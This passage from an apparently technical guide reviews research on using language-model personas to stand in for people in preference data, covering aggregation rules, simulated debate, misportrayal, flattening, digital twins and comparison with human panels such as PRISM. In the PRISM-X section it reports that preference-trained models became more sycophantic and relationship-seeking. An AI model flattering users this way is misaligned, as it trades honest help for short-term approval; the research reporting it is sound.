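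Say the nurses' profiles are 0.1 apart, the teacher's is 1 away from both, and the limit is 0.5. For cut-offs below 0.1, the nurses count separately and the teacher gets a third of the weight. For the rest, they count as one and the teacher gets half. The average is

$$0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.47.$$

With ten such nurses, all 0.1 apart, the teacher would still have 42 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if every persona counted equally.

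Merging similar personas is right only if the number of personas doesn't reflect how many people share their views. If the developer drew the panel at random from a survey, ten similar nurses represent ten respondents, and merging them would erase a real majority. The developer therefore has to know where the personas came from before deciding whether to merge them.

Near-duplicate answers can also change the result, even when every voter is distinct. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward learning can shift when someone adds a near-duplicate response. This happens because it scores answers much as a Borda count does, by their average win rate against the other answers. In the care home example, 60 per cent prefer the home to family care, so the home ranks first. Suppose someone adds a clumsier wording of the family care answer, which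 everyone ranks just below the original. The home still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but the original family care answer now wins 40 per cent against the home and 100 per cent against the clumsier version. Its average rises to 70 per cent, which puts it first. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the data. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) consider the problem especially natural for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

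A developer with some real survey results can use them to weight personas instead of counting them. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) generates a varied pool of personas, records their answers to survey questions, and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the public's answers. The regression drops most personas. Duplicating a persona does not change the result, because the copies share the weight the original would have had. Across 14 waves of an American survey, the method's mean squared error on questions it had not used was 0.014, or a typical error of about 12 percentage points, and each survey cost roughly \$0.80. However, a persona with a weight of 0.2 need not resemble a fifth of the population, and weights fitted to one topic may not suit another.

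### Four rules and four letters

Accurate population weights don't settle whether group size should determine the choice. Suppose the hospital has four draft letters: a detailed three-page letter (W), a medicines timetable (X), a translated sheet with pictures (Y) and one plain page (Z). Personas for three groups that don't overlap have rated each draft out of ten. The numbers here are invented.

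| Letter | Patients fluent in English (70%) | Carers (20%) | Patients with little English (10%) | Population weights | Equal weights | Half the weight to the smallest group | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 4 | 1 | **7.2** | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 |
| X | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6.3 | **6.0** | 5.3 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 | **6.8** | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5** |

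Each rule for combining the personas leads to a different letter. Weighting them by population results in the detailed pages, which patients with little English can barely use. Weighting them equally results in the timetable, but counts each carer three and a half times as much as each fluent patient. Giving half the weight to the smallest group results in the translated sheet. Making the worst-off group as well off as possible results in the plain page, which no group ranks first.

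No set of weights gives the plain page, Z, the highest score. Picking W, X and Y at random with chances of 30, 30 and 40 per cent would give the three groups average ratings of 5.7, 5.5 and 5.2, all above Z's 5, so at least one of W, X and Y beats Z under any weights. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore can't do it by adjusting the weights in the mixture formula and has to use a different rule.

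The worst-off rule also depends more than the averages do on ratings meaning the same thing for every group. If the persona for patients with little English rated every letter three points lower, with zero as the minimum, its order of preference would hardly change and all three averages would still pick the same letters. But the plain page's lowest rating would fall to 2, and the worst-off rule would switch to the translated sheet. A persona would then decide the choice because a model happened to play it as dissatisfied. The rule also needs ratings, which preference pairs don't contain.

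The groups must also be distinct, because the mixture formula fails when they overlap, as Wu and Bodhwani warn. Here, a carer who speaks little English would count twice unless the hospital gave such carers their own group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* instead applies welfare rules to deciding whose labels to buy.

Developers who ask a model for "a fair recommendation" leave it to the model to choose the rule for combining people's preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options. In 1,200 cases, the option with the highest total differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied person. When the prompt named no rule, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases, and they differed in which kind of option they favoured. They applied either rule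 perfectly when told to. When the user reserved the choice of rule for themselves, the models almost always set out the alternatives and asked the user to choose. The hospital should therefore name its rule in the prompt or, better, collect ratings from the personas and combine them outside the model.

It should also check whether people need to share one answer. Sending each group its favourite letter would give ratings of 9, 9 and 10, better than under any of the four rules.

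### Letting the personas argue

A developer can have the personas negotiate an answer instead of combining their views by a fixed rule. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) describes travel recommendation systems in which separate agents speak for tourists, hotels and local communities. The agents exchange proposals, and a mediating model may draft the compromise. Forster and colleagues warn that the agent that speaks first, or most fluently, can dominate. In their own design, which they have not yet tested, each agent submits a ranked list without seeing the others' instructions, and a voting rule combines the lists. They also cite work by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation could favour marginalised groups, while voting rules tended to raise the overall benefit.

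Negotiation is worth the extra effort only if the personas respond to one another somewhat as people would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* tests this with groups of six Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question. Each agent reads the whole discussion and speaks once per round for three rounds, and the researchers privately ask for its position before the debate and after each round. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides. The researchers then ran the same agents alone, showing each only its own earlier speeches. In five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as after the debates. Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this, because the solitary speeches scored at least as high as the debates for reasoning, respect and concern for the common good.

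The same researchers compared simulated debates with a real one. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 after they had studied the issue and 59.2 after three days of discussion. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' records and had them read summaries of both sides and debate in groups of six. Across six models, the agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent. After the debate it ranged from 31 to 49 per cent, so the agents reached the opposite conclusion from the panel with every model.

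The simulated exercise was simpler than the real one, which included expert presentations and question sessions, and each agent's profile contained only five facts. That could explain why the agents' final positions were wrong, but not why discussion made so little difference. Agents that spent the discussion period alone ended within 9 points of those that debated. In every model, agents were less likely to accept an argument attributed to "another participant" than the same argument with no source, while 81 to 93 per cent changed sides when the prompt presented the argument as their own earlier statement.

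Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared how often groups of people and groups of agents reached full agreement. The task was the Wason puzzle, in which people decide which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 groups that had discussed it online and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's answer. In the 45 groups where every human spoke, the humans reached full agreement in 51 per cent. The agents did so in 85 per cent of those groups when DeepSeek's model ran in chat mode and in 96 per cent when it reasoned first.

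Agreement did not indicate accuracy. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, the reasoning agents agreed in 99 per cent of groups and were wrong in 74 per cent. Agreement also did not always come from discussion. On the original puzzle, reasoning agents agreed in 91 per cent of groups even when they could not see one another's messages. Six personas running on one model have different profiles but the same training, so their agreement may be closer to one opinion repeated than to six independent opinions. In chat mode, by contrast, agreement rose from 31 to 87 per cent when the agents could read each other's messages, and the share of groups agreeing on a wrong answer rose from 5 to 32 per cent.

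Using a different model for each persona might not solve this, since all six models in the reactor test finished on the same side. But agents can also agree too little. In a small trial with 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, Shao's agents changed their opinions less readily than the students did. A care home decision is more like that discussion than a card puzzle, but five groups are too few to show whether a care home panel would agree too much or too little.

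A hospital that wants to use a debate should rerun it with each persona answering alone. If the result is the same, the discussion didn't produce the agreement. The debate may still help find arguments, since the Korean personas nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over three rounds. Reasons found this way could go into an Overton answer once the hospital has checked that real patients and carers hold them.

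### The stakeholder with no persona

These methods can only combine the personas already on the panel. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest value, so if every persona chooses the translated sheet less than 10 per cent of the time, no weights can raise the average to 30 per cent. The developer has to add a persona that chooses it more often. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on text about Asian culture to their panel, the distance between the panel's answers and those of people in Asian countries fell by 5 per cent. Adding a model trained on text about African culture reduced the distance for African countries by 7 per cent.

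No weighting can account for a stakeholder group that the developer left out. If the hospital has no persona for patients who speak little English, the remaining personas both prefer the timetable to the translated sheet, fluent patients by 6 to 3 and carers by 9 to 4. Population weights, equal weights and the worst-off rule would then all reject the translated sheet, and the ratings would not show that anyone needed it.

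## What personas get wrong about the people they stand for

A persona for patients who speak little English would make the translated sheet a viable choice again, but only if it rated the letters as those patients do. Personas often fail to do this even when their profiles are accurate, so these errors add to those caused by invented profiles. One such error, called misportrayal, occurs when a persona answers as outsiders imagine a group would rather than as its members do. Another, called flattening, occurs when personas of one group vary less among themselves than its real members do.

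### Answers from the outside

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested for both errors with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models) answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers from members, 100 from imitators and 100 from each model.

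The answers were free text, so the researchers needed to measure how similar they were. Their main method used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. For each persona's answer, they found the nearest answer by a member of the group and the nearest by an outsider, and compared the two distances. They repeated the comparison with five other measures because any single measure could be misleading.

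For a question about what it is like to have a given identity in American society today, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The personas were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The personas were closer to outsiders in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people.

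When GPT-4 wrote an opinion on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to imagine blindness might write that. Someone who has been blind for years is more likely to talk about visas, jobs or border patrols, like any other voter.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the training text. A blind person who posts about immigration seldom mentions their eyesight, so a model can't connect the post with blind people. Text that contains the words "blind person" is often written about blind people by others, so a model told to speak as a blind person draws on the wrong text. The result for White people may have a similar cause, since they rarely mention their own race and other people are more likely to do so.

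If that explanation is right, a name should work better than a label, because authors' names do appear next to what they write. The researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre". Answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real Black men and women, though not all the way. Llama 2's answers for Black men were an exception. Names helped less with White men and women. They also can't show that someone is blind, is non-binary or looks after a parent. The hospital's carer personas may have the same problem as the blind persona, since charities, doctors and journalists write a great deal about carers.

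On annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, the researchers found no misportrayal. Identity made little difference to the answers on these tasks, so a persona had little to get wrong. Preference labeling, such as choosing between two letters, may be closer to annotation than to politics. If so, misportrayal would be less of a concern, but the personas would also add little to the labels.

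### Answers that are too alike

Flattening was more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, a hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually fell into only three of them. Personas of non-binary people repeatedly described how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. One real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated".

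Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way models learn, since training rewards a model for giving high probability to the likeliest text. That can't be the full explanation. Suppose 60 per cent of retired nurses' writing favours the care home and 40 per cent favours family care, and a model gives the care home probability $q$. Its average training loss is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q).$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67. A model that favoured the home 98 per cent of the time would have a loss of 1.58, so this stage of training penalises a model for leaving out the minority.

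Later preference training is a more likely cause of the flattening, since it can turn a 60:40 split into 98:2. Wang and colleagues also suspect it in the GPT models, where the flattening was especially strong. But flattening also appeared in an open model whose makers had removed moralising answers from its training data. Misportrayal may also contribute, if outsiders' descriptions of a group vary less than the group itself does.

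Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not solve the problem. The researchers tried 1.2 and 1.4 instead of the default of 1. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, which was the only reason one measure, a count of unusual word sequences, reached the human level.

Raising the temperature is a weak remedy. A temperature of $T$ raises the odds between two options to the power $1/T$. If a model gives the care home odds of 49 to 1, a temperature of 1.4 reduces them to 16 to 1, which is still a 94:6 split. Getting back to 60:40 would take a temperature of about 9.6, far above the point at which the text becomes incoherent.

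A developer who only wants a wide range of ideas, such as for an Overton answer, may not need demographic personas. Wang and colleagues also tried random descriptions of people, such as someone who likes chicken and rice and has a cat named George. In three of the four models, these produced the most distinct answers of all the prompts tested.

### Five hundred answers about each person

"A person with impaired vision" is a very short profile. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more detail helps, using people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's answers and then acted as that person's digital twin. The researchers ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of these people, covering topics such as misinformation, hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury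 goods, and gave their twins the same questions. They registered the studies and their 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not pick favourable ones afterwards.

To score accuracy, the researchers divided the gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is 1 out of a possible 6, and accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. It is high if people who gave higher answers than others tend to have twins that did too.

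| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers by the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but random answers score 0.629, and choosing the middle of the scale every time would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along it. A score of 0.748 therefore doesn't mean the twins were right three times out of four. A model given no information about the person beat random answers by 0.105, which is most of the twins' advantage. Adding demographics raised accuracy by another 0.012, and adding the person's hundreds of other answers raised it by 0.002, which could be chance.

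The full profile improved the correlation more, raising it from 0.145 to 0.197. That is still low, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Squaring it gives 0.04, so the twins' answers account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation among people on a typical outcome. The correlation without a profile is above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question and the differences affected the model's answers.

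The correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have similar demographics and rate how much they feel a lack of control. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Personas built from demographics answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show which person feels less in control. On one real outcome of this kind, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

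Twins can rank people correctly by strength of preference and still produce wrong preference labels. Suppose one carer prefers the one-page letter by 1 point and another prefers it by 3, and both of their twins lean 2 points too far towards the three-page letter. The first twin then prefers the three-page letter by 1 point, and the second prefers the one-page letter by 1 point. The twins still rank the two carers correctly, but the first twin picks the wrong letter, and a preference pair records only which letter it picks.

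The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed from the person's own by 25 per cent of the scale, but from that of a persona given only the same demographics by just 13 per cent. Even with hundreds of the person's answers, the twin remained close to the typical person of that age, sex, income and party.

The twins were least accurate for people with less education, people with lower incomes, and people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. This is a problem for the hospital because many of the patients most likely to struggle with a discharge letter have little education.

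To find out whether the model or the profiles limited the results, Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on the same profiles and on other participants' real answers to each outcome. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The profiles therefore contained limited information about these outcomes, which restricts how much a better language model could gain from them. Still, without seeing anyone's answers to the new questions, the twins matched the correlation of a statistical model trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on about 75.

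Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek R1 did not significantly improve the results. Setting GPT-4.1's temperature to zero gave the best result, raising the correlation to 0.232.

### Where 85 per cent comes from

The interview-based twins that Park and colleagues introduced in 2024 gave a much more encouraging result. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), one of the papers that still cite this result, reports that the twins matched participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85 per cent as well as participants matched their own answers when asked again. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' findings.

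*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the current version of the interview study, makes the comparison easier. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. For the latest results, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview, survey answers or both, and had it answer 150 survey questions as that person. They removed those questions from its input.

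The 85 per cent figure is the share of answers that a twin got right divided by the share that people repeated two weeks later. The table applies the same calculation to the new results. Its last column instead uses a baseline, the score for giving everybody the most common answer, and shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes.

| Source of the answers | Matched the person's answer | Relative to the person's own consistency | Share of the possible improvement |
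|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that treats everyone as identical already scores 75 per cent on the relative scale, so a score of 85 reflects much less insight into individuals than it might seem to. The interviews still achieved half of the possible improvement, as the last column shows, while demographics achieved almost none.

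Peng and colleagues also point out that the interview study calculated correlation across questions for each person, whereas they calculated it across people for each question. Suppose two carers rate the importance of clear doses, large type and the hospital's logo. One gives 7, 5 and 1, and the other gives 6, 4 and 2. A persona that answers 6, 5 and 1 for both of them correlates at 0.99 with the first carer and 0.94 with the second, because both carers rate doses highest and the logo lowest. But the persona can't show which carer cares more about any of the three.

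The questions differed too. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and work, topics likely to come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and provide a basis for inferring about four in ten. Most of Peng and colleagues' questions were new and had little to do with the profiles. The same twins had a reported relative accuracy of 88 per cent in an earlier test on well-known experiments, so Peng and colleagues' weak results in the new studies are probably due in large part to the questions and the measures.

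Personas built from interviews predicted people's choices in games played for real money no better than those built from demographics. The average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics, 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Personas may have the same problem with preference labels, because a label records a choice rather than an attitude.

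Park and colleagues also repeated several of Peng and colleagues' checks. Personas built from demographics matched the person 61 per cent of the time, but matched a simulation with no information about the person 75 per cent of the time. Personas built from interviews and surveys matched the person more often (73 per cent) than they matched that simulation (64 per cent). Their answers had 87 per cent of the spread of people's answers, compared with 70 per cent for the demographic personas. The gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, but the gap between groups with different religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

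These are the best results so far for personas of particular people, and they suggest that what Peng and colleagues found isn't inevitable. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of people, though they collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it. The work also suggests that newer models don't necessarily flatten less, since the older GPT-4o had shown little of the flattening that Claude Opus 5.5 showed with demographic profiles.

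Interviews shorter than two hours can still be useful. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

### How many people a panel is worth

A developer may not need to predict individuals if the panel gets the average right. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. One way to judge that difference is to work out how many randomly chosen people would give an equally uncertain average.

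If people's answers have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average answer of $n$ people has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting that equal to the square of the twins' error gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} = (0.352\,\sigma)^2 \approx 0.124\,\sigma^2, \qquad n \approx 8.$$

Peng and colleagues round this to about ten people. Both numbers are upper limits, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors and the twins' errors varied between outcomes. For example, errors of 0.1 on one question and 0.604 on another would still average 0.352, but their average squared error would be 0.187, making the panel worth about five people.

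More twins can't raise the ceiling because, as with the effect of a prompt's wording, they share the error. For a panel of $N$ twins, the expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{b^2}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{s^2}{N}}_{\text{chance}}.$$

Here $b$ is the gap between the average answer from an unlimited number of twins and the real average, and $s$ is the spread of the twins' answers. The table uses $b = 0.352\,\sigma$ and assumes that twins' answers vary as much as people's.

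| Number of twins | Squared error, in units of $\sigma^2$ | People who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.224 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.134 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.124 | 8.1 |

Actual digital twins vary less than people, so they would reach the ceiling even sooner. The extra answers can also mislead, because 100,000 of them produce a tiny margin of error around a wrong estimate.

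The same calculation works for percentages. If 60 per cent of retired nurses favour the care home but 80 per cent of the nurse personas do, the squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The average of a random sample of $n$ retired nurses has an expected squared error of $0.6 \times 0.4 / n$, so the whole panel of personas is as accurate, on this measure, as six randomly sampled nurses. Six volunteers from a labelling firm might have a bias of their own.

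Better profiles considerably raise the number of people a panel can be worth. In the interview study, the average error was 0.31 standard deviations for personas built from demographics and 0.16 for those built from interviews and surveys. By the same calculation, those panels are worth at most 10 and 39 people. Building the more accurate panel took interviews with 1,052 people, so it makes no sense for a single question. Park and colleagues recommend such detailed profiles for simulations that researchers will reuse for many purposes.

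Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate a panel's worth differently. They take questions that people have already answered, draw a number of simulated answers to each, calculate a confidence interval as if those answers came from people, and widen it by a fixed factor. They then look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still contain the real average often enough. In one illustration, 40 per cent of people would say yes, but the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time. The interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers, and from about 18 it is so narrow that it misses the real figure of 40 per cent.

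GPT-4o, the best of the eight models tested, was worth about 58 people on 385 American opinion questions. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate pupils, none was worth much more than 20. These numbers don't contradict the ceiling of eight, because they come from different questions and definitions. The models may have had an advantage on the opinion questions, which came from published Pew surveys. A hospital can't tell which of these numbers applies to discharge letters, so it would have to estimate the error from questions that real carers have answered.

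These errors affect the level of an answer. If personas rate every letter half a point too high, the error cancels when the hospital compares two letters. But personas can also exaggerate the difference between the letters. Park and colleagues repeated five experiments with people and simulations. The simulations mostly ranked the experiments correctly by effect size, with correlations above 0.9. However, they exaggerated the typical effect by a factor of 8.2 when based on demographic profiles, and still by 4.9 when based on interviews and surveys. A persona panel may therefore pick the right letter but greatly overstate how much people prefer it.

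### Better informed and more agreeable

Some of the twins' errors consistently lean in one direction. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers showed far more knowledge of subjects such as fees and surcharges than their owners had. Their answers were also more favorable to technology, accepting hiring algorithms more readily and rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. If the hospital asks its personas whether they mind an AI drafting their letter, they will probably object less often than the people they represent.

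Excess knowledge is a bigger problem when personas are used to evaluate the letters themselves. A tired carer may misread a table of doses or not know that "PRN" means "when needed". A persona based on a large language model will interpret both correctly, whatever age and education its profile states. It can produce a preference between letters, but it is a poor way to discover that a letter is confusing.

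Newer models have the same tendency. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, built twins from the same kind of 500-answer profiles with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. They tested 16 experimental effects, most of them well-known quirks of human judgement, and compared the twins with the people profiled. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the effects and Gemma 4 only five. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the twins did in the five models for which the study gives a figure.

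These twins did no better than Peng and colleagues' on individual answers. Their accuracy over 17 tasks was 68 to 72 per cent. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks were no higher than random answers could produce. Correlations across questions within each person were much higher, as in the example of the two carers and the logo.

Zhang and Ma also tested whether a twin's questionnaire score means the same thing as a person's. A personality questionnaire measures a trait such as openness by combining answers to several questions, which works only if the answers are related to one another in the expected way. In one of their two datasets, more than half of the questions contributed to their trait differently in twins than in people. A twin and the person it represents could therefore have the same openness score for different reasons. If a developer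 scores personas on a values questionnaire, those scores may not be comparable with people's either.

To correct the twins, Zhang and Ma used the real answers of a quarter or half of the participants to estimate how far off the twins were on each question, then subtracted that error from the answers of the other participants' twins. This almost eliminated the errors in average trait scores but hardly improved how well the twins distinguished one person from another. Forcing the twins' answers to match the overall distribution of people's answers made them worse at this. A panel can therefore have the right mix of opinions and still assign them to the wrong people, which matters if the developer trains a model on each label together with its profile.

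### What to compare a persona with

An accuracy score means little until the developer knows what simpler methods would have scored on the same questions. These are the main ones:

- **Random answers.** These show where the scale really starts.
- **The most common human answer, given to everybody.** A persona panel that can't beat this doesn't distinguish between people. For groups, the equivalent is the national figure. In the European simulation study, the simulated groups were off by a total variation distance of 0.045 on held-out questions, which looks excellent. But giving every group the national figure was off by only 0.056.
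- **The same model without a profile.** This shows what the profile contributes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire on the basis of people's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve on the models' default answers. The average error partly hid this, because the models did best on people near the middle of each trait and often missed those with very high or very low scores.
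- **The same model with demographics only.** If this does equally well, the developer can save the cost of interviews and questionnaires.
- **Somebody else's profile.** If a stranger's profile predicts a person as well as their own does, the personal details aren't helping.
- **A statistical model trained on real answers.** This shows how much anyone could predict from the same information.
- **The same people, asked again later.** A persona can't be expected to match people more closely than they match themselves.

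Accuracy alone also hides which people the personas get wrong. Suppose the hospital shows its two letters to 100 carers. Seventy choose the one-page letter and 30 choose the three-page one. Their personas choose one page for 90 of them and three pages for 10, and match the carer's own choice in 74 cases. When the hospital asks the carers again two weeks later, 85 make the same choice. These numbers are invented, but they let the hospital work out every measure:

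| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Matches from choosing at random | 50 of 100 |
| Matches from choosing one page for everybody | 70 of 100 |
| Matches by the personas | 74 of 100 |
| Accuracy relative to the carers' own consistency | 87% |
| Share of the possible improvement over one page for everybody | 4 of 15 points, or 27% |
| Correlation across carers | 0.29 |
| Spread of the personas' choices relative to the carers' | 65% |
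| Carers who chose one page, matched by their persona | 67 of 70 |
| Carers who chose three pages, matched by their persona | 7 of 30 |
| Number of carers the panel's average is worth | about 5 |

The hospital could truthfully report a relative accuracy of 87 per cent, even though its personas give the wrong preference for 23 of the 30 carers who want the longer letter, and show a 90:10 split when the carers' actual split is 70:30.

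## Collecting preferences from people, and how personas compare

The hospital could calculate those measures only because 100 carers had chosen a letter themselves. It could therefore drop the personas and train a model on the carers' own choices. In this approach, called direct preference collection, people choose, rate or deliberate, and a developer uses their answers as the target. It avoids the errors that come from imitating people but has errors of its own, so to be fair, personas should be compared with the data that real projects have managed to collect.

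### Fifteen hundred people rate chatbots

PRISM is a record of real people's conversations with chatbots, and several persona projects took questions or preferences from it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, to recruit 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Each participant described their background and values and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial where they lived.

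Up to four of 21 models responded to each opening message. The participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses, each linked to the profile of the person who rated it.

The task took 70 minutes on average at £9 an hour, so participants' pay came to about £15,750, or 58p for each of the 27,172 messages whose responses they rated. That total excludes Prolific's fees and the researchers' time. It is still a small fraction of the \$500,000 contract that Lambert describes, so a lack of money doesn't always explain a lack of human labels.

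The sample is broad but uneven. Two fifths of the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States, where the researchers could match them to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. All participants had to speak English, and the sample as a whole leans White, Western and educated.

The models' rankings depended on who was sampled. PaLM 2, an early Google model, ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Kirk and colleagues also let panels of different people pick one model for everybody, then measured how well it suited the rest. In the American sample, models picked by panels of 100 White participants served the population at least as well on average as those picked by representative panels, but served non-White participants worse. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only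 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

Style also affects ratings. The researchers told the models to stay under about 50 words so that length wouldn't decide the scores. Longer answers still scored higher, as did numbered lists and answers that ended with a question, while refusals scored lower. Together, these features explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores. The priorities participants stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. A persona built from someone's stated values may therefore predict that person's choices poorly, even if the person stated them sincerely.

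### The same people two years later

PRISM alone couldn't show whether people would like a model trained on their ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained such models and took them back to 530 of the original participants. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an unmodified Llama model
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt
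- a model trained with DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences
- a model trained to adapt to each participant

The adaptive model learned a short numerical code for each person, which it read before the person's message. If $L$ is the DPO loss on a preference pair, training reduced

$$\alpha\, L(\text{with the person's code}) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\text{with a generic code}).$$

The first term trains the model on this participant's preferences, and the second trains it on the preferences participants share so that it can also respond to people who did not participate.

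Participants preferred both trained models to the unmodified one and to the one with a description in its prompt. The personal codes added little to pooled training, so most of the gain came from general improvement rather than personalisation. Singh and colleagues' test with real users could not separate the two. The codes may have added little partly because each person had contributed few comparisons, typically 19. A pooled model can also pick up something about users from the questions they ask.

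Both trained models became wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Participants rated this behavior highly in conversations that lasted a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues worry about its effects over months, which such ratings can't capture. An accurate persona's ratings would have the same fault, since it would also rate flattery highly.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each of the 530 participants in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the people did, but on individual judgements they agreed with the participants far less than the participants agreed with themselves. The simulated users also brought up different topics, resembled one another more, and were more strongly influenced by a response's position on the screen.

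A developer could have used the simulation to learn which model people liked best, but not to get each participant's preferences as training labels. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Peng and colleagues found no significant gain from replacing its successor with newer models.

### Choosing from what is on offer

If the hospital asks carers to choose between two long letters, those who want pictures can't say so. Most preference datasets have the same weakness because a language model writes the options.

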